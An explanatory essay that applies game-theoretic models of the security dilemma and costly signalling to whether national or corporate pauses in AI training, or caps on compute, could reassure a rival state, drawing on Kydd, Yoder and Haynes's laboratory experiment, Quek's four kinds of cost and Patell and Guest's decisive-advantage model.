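# Reversible steps and costly signals in AI restraint: whether a pause or a compute cap can reassure a rival without undue risk

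## What a concession can tell a rival, and what it can cost

In international relations, reassurance is a state's attempt to convince a rival that it does not intend to attack or exploit that rival. States have traditionally tried to do this by cutting arms, joining treaties and passing up chances to expand. A state could now also pause the training of its most capable AI models, or cap the computing power that goes into them, partly in the hope that a rival would judge its aims to be benign and hold back too. Political scientists and economists developed theories about armies, fleets and job applicants that can be used to examine whether such a step would persuade a rival and how much danger the state would accept by taking it.

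### The security dilemma

No authority above states can enforce their promises, so each state looks after its own safety, and much of what makes one state safer makes others less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. The idea dates from around 1950, and later models build on the version in Jervis (1978), *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. One of his examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet strong enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their trade and colonies.

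Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line, while Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone built one. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to end up no better or worse off. He concluded in favour of the railway, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

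### Two types of state

How much a state should worry depends on what its rival wants. Glaser, in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), distinguishes states that seek only security from states motivated by "greed", a desire to expand or to revise the existing order. In formal models, a benign state prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a rival's restraint, while a greedy state has the opposite preference. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) assigns the following payoffs to the four possible outcomes, where a higher number is better for the state.

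| Outcome | Benign state | Greedy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It competes while the rival holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both compete | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back while the rival competes | −1 | −1 |

Two benign states face what game theorists call a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to chase a rabbit. Each state does best if both cooperate, and each will cooperate if it expects the other to. A greedy state, like a player in the prisoner's dilemma, does better by competing whatever its rival does.

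The benign state does not know which type of rival it faces. Its trust, written *t*, is the probability it assigns to the rival being benign. Suppose a benign rival would hold back and a greedy one would compete. The benign state then expects a payoff of 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from holding back and *t* from competing, so holding back is better only if *t* is above one half. Two states that would both prefer restraint will therefore compete if each thinks the other is probably greedy.

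Much of the practical argument about how to treat a rival depends on this number. In a 2011 article for GW Research, his university's magazine, Glaser traced the Cold War quarrel between American hawks and doves to it. Hawks thought the Soviet Union was highly expansionist and wanted more arms to deter it, while doves thought Soviet leaders acted mostly from insecurity and wanted policies that would reduce their fears. He saw a similar split forming over China. According to Glaser's *Fear Factor* (2024), the standard prescription for a greedy state is deterrence, but an insecure state is a harder case because measures meant to deter it may add to the fear that drives it.

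Even a correct reading of a rival can become outdated. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors and that a state content today may become dissatisfied later.

### Why words alone tell little

A benign state could try to reassure a rival by saying that it is benign. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Such messages can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give the example of a job applicant who would be miserable in a job that did not suit her abilities. She has no reason to lie about them, so the employer can believe her.

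Both hunters in a stag hunt want the same outcome, but Farrell and Rabin relay an objection by the game theorist Robert Aumann that neither learns anything from the other's promise to hunt stag. In Farrell and Rabin's version, each hunter gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8. A hunter who has already decided on rabbits still gains if her partner believes she will hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would therefore make the promise whether or not she meant to keep it. Farrell and Rabin take this seriously but still suspect that talk would help a good deal. Their hunters, however, know each other's preferences. The motive to lie is stronger when one party might be greedy. In Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, a greedy state gains 2 points by talking a rival into unilateral restraint, while a benign state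 that meant to compete anyway would gain 1.

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), reached a similar result for threats. If a state loses nothing by making an announcement, it will make whichever one serves it best, regardless of its real intentions, so the listener should ignore it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". States are tempted to exaggerate their resolve when they threaten and their harmlessness when they reassure, so the listener faces the same problem in both cases.

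Formal models give mixed results on whether talk helps wary states cooperate. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) model two countries that are slightly unsure whether military technology currently favours attack or defence. They find that in many situations, talking beforehand does not produce cooperation, though they acknowledge earlier models in which it sometimes does. Nobody in this literature claims that a greedy state would find it hard to declare good intentions.

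### How a step changes trust

Actions can do better if they appeal more to one type of state than to the other. A costly signal is an action that reveals a state's aims because one type loses more by taking it than the other does. A large loss is not enough by itself, because if both types lose and gain the same amount from a step, a greedy state will take it as readily as a benign one.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. Let *b* be the probability that a benign state would take a certain step, and *g* the probability that a greedy state would. An observer who sees the step should move from trust *t* to

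*t′* = *tb* / [*tb* + (1 − *t*)*g*].

A suspicious rival might start with trust at 20% and then see a step that benign states take 80% of the time and greedy states 40%. The numerator is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the denominator is 0.16 + (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.48, so trust rises to 0.16/0.48, or 33%. If both types took the step equally often, whether always or one time in ten, trust would stay at 20%.

With the payoffs in the table, trust of 33% would not be enough, because a benign state holds back only if its trust is above 50%. To raise a rival's trust from 20% to above 50% in one move, a state must take a step that benign states are more than four times as likely to take as greedy ones. Declining a step also affects trust. In the same example, a state that declines lowers its rival's trust to about 8%, because greedy states decline three times as often as benign ones.

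At one extreme, which game theorists call a separating outcome, benign states take the step and greedy states refuse it, so an observer learns which type it faces. At the other, a pooling outcome, both types act alike and the observer learns nothing. In a pooling outcome, both types can show restraint, with greedy states cooperating only until the stakes are higher, or both can compete because benign states are too afraid to take the step.

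### Present cost, exposure and reversal

Discussions of concessions often fail to distinguish three properties of a step. The first is its immediate cost in money, time or lost opportunities. The second is exposure, which is what the state loses if its rival exploits the step before the state can respond. The third is reversal cost, which is the money, time and reputation needed to undo the step.

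A concession's cost, its reversibility and the risk it carries can vary independently. A government that leaves a large data centre idle for a month loses a lot of money, because the chips age whether or not anyone uses them, yet it could have the machines running again within days. Crushing a warehouse of obsolete chips is irreversible but costs almost nothing. Switching off an early-warning radar for a night also costs nothing and takes a moment to undo, but a state that does so may have no chance to undo it if its enemy attacks that night. Calling the radar gesture "cheap and reversible" would be accurate but would omit the risk of attack, which is what matters about it.

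Jervis gives exposure the most weight of the three, arguing that fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. The payoffs above support his view. If a state that holds back alone loses *k* instead of 1, holding back is worthwhile for a benign state only if *k* is smaller than *t*/(1 − *t*), the odds that the rival is benign. The loss must therefore be below 4 at 80% trust and below 0.25 at 20%.

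A state with little exposure can also wait to see what the other side does, instead of competing first out of fear. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions before responding, but Austria would have been in grave danger by then. So the same concession may expose one state far more than another.

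Informed people can also disagree about how exposed a single state is. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead meant near-certain catastrophe. Similarly, in AI, someone who expects the leading developer's country to gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals and keep doing so) will think a delay leaves a state badly exposed, while others would regard the same delay as a nuisance.

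Easy reversal reduces a state's exposure only if the state notices that a rival is exploiting its restraint and recovers before the damage is done. How quickly it can recover depends on breakout time, the time between deciding to abandon a restraint and regaining the capability given up. If breakout takes three months and the rival can do the damage in one, the option to reverse offers poor protection.

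### Pauses, caps and who can order them

A developer produces a capable AI model through a training run, a computation that takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. A developer that pauses a run stops it and saves the model, so that the run can later resume from the saved copy. "Pause" can also mean deciding not to start the next run.

In AI, "compute" means both computation and the hardware that performs it. A compute cap limits either the computation used for one training run or the chips or data-centre power that a state may have. A state whose single training runs are capped can keep building data centres.

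A company can pause its own training, as OpenAI did in 2026, or limit its own runs, but it cannot cap a whole country's chips. A government could impose a pause or a limit on runs on every developer in its territory, by law or through licence terms, and two governments could agree to do so together.

This division of authority complicates the theory, which treats a state as one actor with one set of aims. Glaser concedes in GW Research that this is inaccurate but defends it as a useful simplification. It is harder to defend for AI. In a brief on costly signals, CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that private companies lead much of the innovation and that their incentives may diverge from those of their home state. A company may pause because it fears an accident or a lawsuit, in which case the pause tells a foreign government little about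 what the company's own government wants. A government that promises restraint also has to make its companies comply, and its rival has to believe that it can. CSET suggests that officials and companies are more credible when their messages agree, but warns that companies may weigh the costs of a signal differently from governments, and that officials who lack context can misread a signal.

A state choosing a first step therefore faces two conflicting demands. To be informative, the step must be one that greedy states would mostly refuse, usually because it means losing something that counts in the contest, which a benign state would lose too. A cautious state would prefer a step that gives up little, leaves it little exposed and is easy to reverse, but a greedy state could take that step just as comfortably, gain its rival's trust and resume when it suited. Offensive realists, who hold that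 states must assume the worst of one another, believe that a step large enough to persuade a rival is rarely safe enough to take. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that steps meeting both demands exist if benign states are more willing than greedy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The question for AI is whether any pause or cap is large enough that a greedy state would decline it and small enough that a benign state could recover if its rival took advantage.

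## How large a first step must be

Kydd's answer to the offensive realists comes from a model in which two states interact over two rounds, so each can learn from the other's behaviour in the first round before the second begins. Kydd published a version in 2000 and applied it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. He returned to it in chapter 7 of his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). If we replace the model's general payoffs with numbers, we can calculate how much must be at stake in the first round before a state's behaviour reveals its aims.

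### A trial round before the main one

In each of the two rounds, both states choose at the same time whether to cooperate or compete. After the first round, each sees what the other did, revises its trust and chooses again. The second round stands for the larger decision, which in AI might be whether to keep to a lasting limit on training. The first round has the same payoffs as the second, each multiplied by α, the first-round stakes, so it matters a fifth as much as the second if α is 0.2 and twice as much if α is 2. To convert α into weeks of paused training, one would need to estimate how much a state loses with each week.

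Yoder and Haynes used the following second-round payoffs when they tested the model on people, paying them in dollars.

| Second-round outcome | Benign state | Greedy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 0.67 |
| It competes while the rival cooperates | 0.67 | 1 |
| Both compete | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| It cooperates while the rival competes | 0 | 0 |

These are the payoffs from the earlier table with 1 added and the result divided by 3, so a benign state still needs trust above 50% before it will cooperate in a single round. Two benign states with less trust than that would compete in the second round and get 0.33 each, when they could have had 1 each. They can avoid this if benign states cooperate in the first round and greedy states do not, because a benign state could then safely cooperate in the second round with any rival that cooperated in the first.

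This arrangement holds only if neither type would gain by acting like the other. The limits below come from arithmetic on Yoder and Haynes's payoffs and are not quoted from their work or Kydd's.

Both types can gain the same amount by appearing benign. A benign rival will cooperate in the second round with a state that cooperated in the first. This raises the state's second-round payoff from 0.33 to 1, whether it is benign and cooperates too or is greedy and exploits its rival. The state gets this gain of two thirds only if the rival is benign, so the expected gain is 2*t*/3.

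A greedy state loses more than a benign one by cooperating in the first round. It always gives up α/3, because it gets two thirds of α instead of α if the rival cooperates, and nothing instead of a third of α if the rival competes. A benign state also loses α/3 if the rival competes, but it gains α/3 if the rival cooperates, since it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the rival. Its expected loss is therefore (1 − 2*t*)α/3.

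A greedy state will refuse to imitate a benign one if its loss is at least as large as its expected gain, which means that

α ≥ 2*t*.

A benign state will dare to cooperate if its expected loss is no larger than its expected gain, which for trust below one half means that

α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

If trust is 20% and the first round is worth half as much as the second (α = 0.5), either type can expect to gain 0.13 in the second round by cooperating in the first. A greedy state would have to give up 0.17 in the first round to get this gain, so it refuses, while a benign state would give up only 0.10, so it cooperates. If α were 0.2, a greedy state would give up only 0.07, and it would cooperate in order to exploit its rival later. If α were 1, a benign state would expect to lose 0.20 in the first round and would not take the risk.

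Yoder and Haynes list the model's predictions for 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and the two limits match all but one. The exception, trust of one third with α equal to 2, lies exactly on the upper limit. A benign state is indifferent there, and Yoder and Haynes classify the case as one in which everybody competes.

If the first round is larger than this range allows, both types compete in both rounds and neither state learns the other's type. If it is too small and trust is low, greedy states sometimes cooperate in the first round to appear benign. Benign states then cannot rely on first-round cooperation, so they cooperate only some of the time in the second round, and a few lose heavily to a rival that was pretending. If the first round is small and trust is above 50%, every greedy state pretends and deceives any benign state it faces.

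### The margin for error

The table gives the range of workable stakes at four levels of trust. Its last column shows how far a state aiming for the middle of the range can miss in either direction and still stay within it.

| Trust | Smallest step a greedy state refuses | Largest step a benign state dares to take | Tolerable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 25% |
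| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 11% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 5% |

A workable step exists at every level of trust, but the range of workable steps narrows quickly as trust falls. The tolerable error equals the odds that the rival is benign, *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the level of trust. At 10% trust, a state would have to judge the importance of its first step to within 11%. A government is unlikely to know the value of a month's delay in AI development that precisely.

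Deeply distrustful rivals need smaller first steps than moderately distrustful ones. A greedy state can only exploit a rival that is willing to cooperate, so if it thinks such rivals are rare, a small sacrifice is enough to deter it from taking the step. A benign state also becomes less willing to take risks as its trust falls, so the largest step it will take shrinks too, and faster than the smallest step that would reassure its rival.

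Misjudging the level of trust is as harmful as misjudging the size of the step. The ranges of suitable step sizes for 10% and 20% trust do not overlap. If negotiators design a paired first step for 20% trust and the true figure is 10%, two benign governments will both decline it. If the true figure is 33%, most of the steps they might choose are small enough for a greedy government to take in bad faith.

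### The offensive realists' objection

Offensive realists doubt that states can find such a range in practice. Yoder and Haynes cite John Mearsheimer, among others, for the general claim that uncertainty about a rival's intentions is intractable, and Evan Braden Montgomery (2006) and Sebastian Rosato (2015) for the specific objection to reassuring signals. The objectors argue that when states are insecure or distrustful, cooperation is too dangerous even for a benign state. When exploitation is difficult or unlikely, greedy states cooperate too and wait for a better opportunity. The objectors call this a Goldilocks problem and think that conditions rarely, if ever, fall between these two extremes.

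Kydd replies that benign and greedy states are equally afraid of being exploited, but only greedy states also give up a chance to exploit the other side when they cooperate. Benign states are therefore always more willing to cooperate, so there must be some level of stakes at which they will cooperate and greedy states will not. In his book he concludes that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". Yoder and Haynes agree, and argue that since rational states cannot ignore informative signals, they cannot assume the worst about everyone either. They conclude that offensive realism is incoherent as a theory of rational behaviour. They add that later models extend Kydd's result to rivals whose relative power is shifting, which offensive realists had rightly identified as an extra obstacle.

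The reply refutes the claim that no informative step can exist. It is weaker against someone who accepts the arithmetic but doubts that governments can choose a step within so narrow a range. Each state in the model knows the payoffs, the stakes and the level of trust, but a real government would have to guess all three. Yoder and Haynes point out in a footnote that the range shrinks as trust declines.

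Whatever the stakes and the level of trust, if each state expects the other to compete in both rounds, neither can do better by cooperating. Kydd sets this outcome aside because he finds it unrealistic that states with enough trust would settle on it when both could gain from cooperation, and Yoder and Haynes follow him. That seems reasonable for states that already half trust each other, but it is harder to accept for rivals at 10% trust, who have expected the worst of each other for years.

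Acharya and Ramsay give the pessimists a formal argument. In their model, countries are slightly uncertain about military technology, and a country that reads the technology as clearly favouring attack will compete. A country with a slightly more reassuring reading worries that its rival got the worse one and will compete, so it competes too. The same reasoning then applies to a country with a still more reassuring reading, and so on without end. Both countries therefore compete however precise their readings are, even if each is certain that the other wants only security. Acharya and Ramsay treat this endless chain of doubt as a metaphor for the suspicions of real leaders. Yoder and Haynes answer that the countries in this model can only talk beforehand and cannot take a costly first step, so the result does not refute Kydd. They are correct, but the model is still a reason to think that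 Kydd's optimism may depend heavily on his assumption that both sides understand the situation in the same way.

A more important limitation for AI is that Kydd's states take the first step simultaneously, which suits a paired pause better than a unilateral one. If the rival is certain to compete in the first round and then decides how to respond, either type loses α/3 by cooperating, because a benign state no longer has any chance that the rival will cooperate too. Afterwards, a greedy state can exploit a trusting rival at no risk to itself, while a benign state has to cooperate with a rival that has not yet revealed its own type. The greedy state therefore has at least as much reason to take the step. With these payoffs, no unilateral step of any size separates the types unless a greedy state loses something extra by taking it.

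### Whether there is a minimum level of trust

A recent article that uses almost the same model appears to contradict Kydd. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that domestic policies often build trust between rivals better than arms reductions do, because they reveal a state's intentions without exposing it to exploitation. McManus and her coauthors first model foreign-policy signals alone, and find a minimum level of trust below which benign states will not cooperate in either round.

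Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the first round. Their basic model repeats one game at the same stakes, so a distrustful state cannot start smaller. Yoder and Haynes's payoffs also produce a minimum level of trust if α is fixed. When α is 1, a benign state will risk cooperation only if trust is at least 25%. The minimum is about 17% when α is 0.5 and about 8% when it is 0.2. It approaches zero as the first round shrinks, which is why Kydd, who lets the stakes vary, finds no minimum.

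Fixed stakes explain only part of the minimum. In McManus and her coauthors' illustrative payoffs, a greedy state gets 1.5 from exploiting its rival, a benign state gets 1 from mutual cooperation, and both get 0 if both compete. With equal stakes in the two rounds, these payoffs imply a minimum of 30%. Letting the first-round stakes vary lowers it to about 17%.

This is because at very low trust, both types of state expect the rival to compete in the first round, so both expect to lose about the same amount by cooperating. The type with more to gain in the second round will accept the larger loss. In Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, both types have the same amount to gain, and the small chance of mutual cooperation in the first round makes the benign state willing to accept the larger loss. In the other set of payoffs, the greedy state has 50% more to gain than the benign state, so at low enough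 trust it will accept a larger loss whatever the stakes.

Kydd's "no matter how mistrustful" claim therefore holds only if greedy states do not value later exploitation too highly. Reassurance in his 2000 article depends on a similar condition, which could well fail in AI. A greedy government might expect a decisive strategic advantage from exploiting its rival in the second round, and might accept a long pause to get it. If second-round exploitation were worth 3 to a greedy state instead of 1, with Yoder and Haynes's other payoffs unchanged, the state would refuse only steps of at least 8*t*. No first step would then separate the types unless trust was already at least 37.5%.

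How likely this is depends on what governments believe about AI. Someone who expects a modest, temporary benefit from a lead has little reason to disagree with Kydd's conclusion. Someone who expects a decisive lead should doubt that any first step of the kind he describes, whatever its size, would reveal a greedy rival. McManus and her coauthors propose starting with steps whose payoff depends little on what the rival does, which would make a benign state much less afraid to take them.

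### What people did in the laboratory

The model assumes that states calculate well and expect their rivals to do the same. Yoder and Haynes tested how closely people fit this assumption with 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, in 18 sessions at Purdue University that yielded 8,046 observations. In each session, subjects played the two-round game between 24 and 43 times, with a randomly chosen partner each time, and could not talk to each other. Some received the benign payoffs and others the greedy ones. Each subject knew his or her own type and the chance that the partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first-round stakes were set at one of six values between 0.2 and 2. After the first round, subjects saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a prize of 50 cents and stated how confident they were.

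Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured cooperation. The model predicts that benign players will cooperate in the first round under 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and that pairs of benign players will always cooperate in the second round under 14 of them. Preliminary trials with trust at one third had produced much less cooperation than predicted, so Yoder and Haynes added the two higher levels of trust. They reasoned that a theory which fails under the best conditions probably fails elsewhere too.

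The players' behaviour followed the pattern Kydd predicted. Benign players cooperated in the first round about equally often when the stakes (α) were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and less often above that. Greedy players already cooperated much less often at 0.4 than at 0.2. As a result, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when α was 0.2 but nearly 85% when it was 2. Players noticed the difference, and their trust rose more after cooperation at high stakes than at low stakes.

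If roughly half of all players were benign, as the three levels of trust imply, these percentages mean that a benign player was at most about 1.5 times as likely as a greedy one to cooperate at the lowest stakes, and between five and six times as likely at the highest. By Bayes' rule, raising trust from 20% to 50% takes a fourfold ratio. Only the highest stakes clearly exceeded that ratio, the lowest being far below it, but the highest stakes also deterred many benign players from sending the signal.

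The effects were much smaller than the model predicts. Pairs of benign players did best at intermediate stakes, but with all levels of trust combined, their highest rate of second-round cooperation was just over 40%, when α was 0.6. With trust at two thirds, the highest rate was 54%, at equal stakes. With trust at one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time at stakes between 0.4 and 1, although the model predicts complete success at 0.8 and at 1. Individual players cooperated more often than these figures suggest, because a pair succeeds only if both players cooperate. If players chose independently, a 40% success rate for pairs would mean that each player cooperated about 63% of the time.

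Excessive pessimism seems to have caused some of the failures. Yoder and Haynes found that benign players competed in 43.4% of the situations where cooperating in the first round would have been the better choice, given how the other subjects actually behaved. With trust at two thirds and α at 0.6, cooperating in the first round brought an expected $0.91 over the whole game, compared with $0.65 for competing.

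The players who competed when they should have cooperated also drew worse conclusions from what they saw. After watching their partner cooperate, they raised their trust by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 25 for benign players who had cooperated. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Behaviour hardly changed with practice over a session. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that risk aversion may have contributed, but they conclude that some people are disposed to worst-case thinking and that the lack of a world government does not make it rational.

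Even a government without that disposition would have to allow for it in its rival. The earlier calculation assumes that a benign rival always cooperates in the first round. If a benign rival sometimes competes in the first round, and then competes again in the second, the calculation should instead use the probability that the rival is benign *and* cooperates. Suppose trust is one third and benign rivals compete 43% of the time. That probability is then 19%, and the workable range for α shifts from 0.67 to 2 down to about 0.38 to 0.61. This would fit the preliminary trials, in which reassurance worked best at lower stakes than Yoder and Haynes had expected. A government that correctly estimates a rival's aims may still choose too large a first step if it overlooks how frightened the rival is.

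### From students to governments

The subjects were undergraduates playing for a dollar or so, and their behaviour may not reveal much about governments. Yoder and Haynes argue that using students strengthens their first finding. If students are less practised in strategy than policymakers, they should stray further from the model, yet they still followed its general pattern. By the same reasoning, using students weakens the second finding, because policymakers might cooperate more often and come closer to Kydd's predictions.

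Yoder and Haynes doubt that policymakers would choose very differently from the Purdue students. Earlier research found that students and military officers made different choices, but that research used realistic scenarios, and background and training matter less in an abstract game with fixed payoffs. Many of the students were also taking a highly ranked economics degree, so they probably understood the incentives better than most people would. Yoder and Haynes think optimists now have to show that policymakers are less prone to worst-case thinking.

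That is a fair request, but comparing students with policymakers leaves out much of what separates the laboratory from a rivalry between states. The students met a new partner in every game and could lose very little, whereas a government faces the same rival for decades and could lose a great deal, which may make it calculate more carefully or simply make it more afraid. The students also had an easier task, because they knew the exact odds that their partner was benign and the exact payoffs for both types, and they saw without error what the partner had done. Two governments considering a first step in AI would have to estimate all of this.

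The experiment also did not test the hardest cases, in which trust is below one third. At one third, the model's upper limit for α is three times the lower limit, but at 10% it is only a quarter higher. Players who were too pessimistic to use the wider range would probably do no better with the narrower one.

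## Which costs a greedy state would refuse to pay

If a government publicly burned a billion dollars to prove its good faith, its rival would learn mainly that it had a billion dollars to spare. A greedy government could burn just as much, and might burn more if it expected to profit from looking harmless.

Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a credible signal must be costly to a dishonest sender but need not cost an honest one anything. An ideal first step would therefore cost a benign state nothing and a greedy state a great deal. Whether a greedy state refuses a real step depends on what the step costs it and on what it would gain if the rival believed the signal.

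### Four ways to pay

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader ties his hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish him for breaking. He sinks costs by spending money at the outset that he can't recover whatever he does next, for instance on mobilising troops. In Fearon's models, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

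*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) distinguishes these signals by when the state bears the cost and whether that cost depends on its later conduct. Together these distinctions give four kinds of cost, and Quek added the two that follow. An instalment cost falls due in the future whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. A state bears a reducible cost at once but can offset it later by doing what it said it would do. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters to show that it is ready to fight. If it does fight, the shelters reduce its losses, which offsets part of their cost. The table adds an AI example of each kind from CSET's brief.

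| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Whether later conduct changes the bill | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk | Now | No | Building large facilities for testing AI |
| Instalment | Later | No | Keeping accounts of how data centres use their AI chips |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the state recovers the cost by keeping its word | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

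CSET's purposes were broader than reassuring a rival about a decisive lead, and its case studies cover military autonomy, democratic values and the release of language models. Most of its examples are weak evidence on the narrower question of reassurance. A greedy government wants systems that work, so it would gladly promise to test its models and would build the testing facilities. It would have every reason to keep that promise, so it would never face the penalty for breaking it. Investing in interpretable models would pay off as much for it as for a benign government, since a reliable system is useful whatever its owner's aims.

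Chip accounting is more promising because a government planning a secret training run would object to what the accounts might reveal, if its rival could check them. The running costs don't help distinguish the two types, since either could easily afford them.

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. Quek divides the cost of the nuclear base into the sunk cost of building it and the instalments needed to maintain it. The costs of a pause in AI training can be divided in a similar way. The revenue lost in the first weeks is a sunk cost, while a public promise not to resume ties the government's hands to the extent that somebody would punish it for resuming. The total cost of a pause could therefore be large but consist almost entirely of costs that a greedy government would accept.

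In December 2017 Quek tested how 1,707 American adults recruited online judged the four kinds of cost. Each participant read about a country that threatened war over territory and attached one kind of cost to the threat. The cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly". Participants rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made the threat more credible only at 10, but a reducible cost did so even at 2.

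These results do not apply directly to reassurance. The country in the experiment recovered its reducible cost by going to war, whereas a reassuring state would have to recover it by keeping the peace. Sunk costs also mean something different. When a country spends heavily on a threat, it shows how badly it wants the territory, as it intends. Heavy spending to look harmless instead shows how badly the country wants its rival to relax, which a greedy state may want more than any other state does.

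### When the prize is decisive

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the most extreme version of this problem, in which the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI and its adversaries are tempted to start a preventive war to stop it. By "restraint" they mean that the United States would not use the advantage to threaten other countries' survival, even if it easily could. They leave aside the option of delaying or preventing the advantage itself, which is what a pause or a compute cap would do. Their models still show how much a greedy state would give up to keep its chance of gaining such an advantage.

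The game has three moves. The state, which knows whether it is benign or greedy, first chooses a signal with a cost *m*. Its rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the state obtains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Each side loses *c* in a war. The rival loses *V_B* if it is exploited, which is more than *c*, so it would fight if it were sure that exploitation was coming. A greedy state gains *V_D* from exploiting its advantage, and *V_D* is zero for a benign state. The table shows what a greedy state ends up with after sending each kind of signal.

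| Kind of cost | The rival attacks | The state exploits its advantage | The state refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −*c* | *V_D* − *m* | 0 |
| Sunk | −*c* − *m* | *V_D* − *m* | −*m* |
| Instalment | −*c* | *V_D* − *m* | −*m* |
| Reducible | −*c* − *m* | *V_D* − *m* | 0 |

Suppose that each side would lose 1 in a war, that the prize is worth 10 to a greedy state, and that the rival will attack any state that sends no signal. A benign state will pay a sunk cost of up to 1 to avoid the war. A greedy state will pay up to 11, because by paying it avoids the war and also gains the prize. Any sum large enough to deter a greedy state would also deter a benign one, so sunk costs cannot show which type a state is. They also do nothing to restrain a greedy state later, because the money is gone whether or not the state exploits its advantage.

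Instalments fail for the same reason, since the state owes them whatever it does. Quek notes that a state may be able to stop paying some kinds of instalment. This would make them a worse signal, because a greedy state with a decisive advantage could stop, while a benign state that kept its word would go on paying.

Tying hands does affect the final decision. A greedy state gets *V_D* − *m* (the prize minus the penalty) if it breaks its promise and 0 if it keeps it, so it will keep the promise if *V_D* ≤ *m*. If the prize is worth 10, the penalty must be at least 10. A benign state never incurs the penalty, but a greedy state facing one this large will also make the promise, to avoid a war, and then keep it. In this pooling outcome, both types show restraint, so the rival is safe but learns nothing about the state's aims.

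Patell and Guest find one special case in which tying hands separates the types. A greedy state might fear leaving its advantage unused, because the rival could later build powerful AI of its own. If this fear lowers its payoff from refraining by *r*, the types can separate when *r* is at least *c* and the penalty is at least *V_D* + *c*. Suppose the penalty is 12 and *r* is 2. A greedy state that sent the signal would then end up with −2 whether it exploited its advantage or refrained. It would prefer war, which would leave it with −1, so it sends no signal. The rival learns that the state is greedy, but only in circumstances that lead straight to war. Yoder reports a related finding from other models of reassurance, in which the greediest states pursue their aims at once and accept the opposition this provokes.

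Reducible costs give much the same results as tying hands. A greedy state refrains if it would forfeit at least *V_D* by exploiting its advantage, and the types separate only if the greedy state fears an unused advantage more than it fears war. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals because the state puts up something material, for example by leaving assets with a third party. But a benign state has to provide the whole sum in advance, and in their model it loses that sum if the rival attacks anyway.

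### Who would impose the penalty

In this model, an honest state loses nothing by promising to suffer an enormous penalty if it breaks its word. But the promise would reassure a rival only if someone were likely to impose the penalty, and it is hard to find anyone who would. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish one another by withholding future cooperation, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer need it.

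The experimental evidence on voters is mixed. Yoder cites studies in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for breaking threats, or did not punish them at all. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that such punishment can make assurances credible. Even if Takei is right, a penalty large enough to make an ordinary promise credible may be far too small when breaking the promise could bring lasting dominance. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a state that wrecked its reputation would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have prospered peacefully, but they doubt this would be enough by itself. They also think sunk costs could help modestly, since voters may resent a broken promise more if the government has spent heavily on it.

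The size of the penalty is part of what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A signal has to reassure the rival about a future in which the state is much stronger, and a penalty that looks serious now may look trivial then. If powerful AI made an economy ten times larger, a deposit worth 5% of today's national income would be worth only 0.5% of the new national income. Good behaviour also becomes a poorer guide to what the state will do later, because it may behave well only while others can constrain it.

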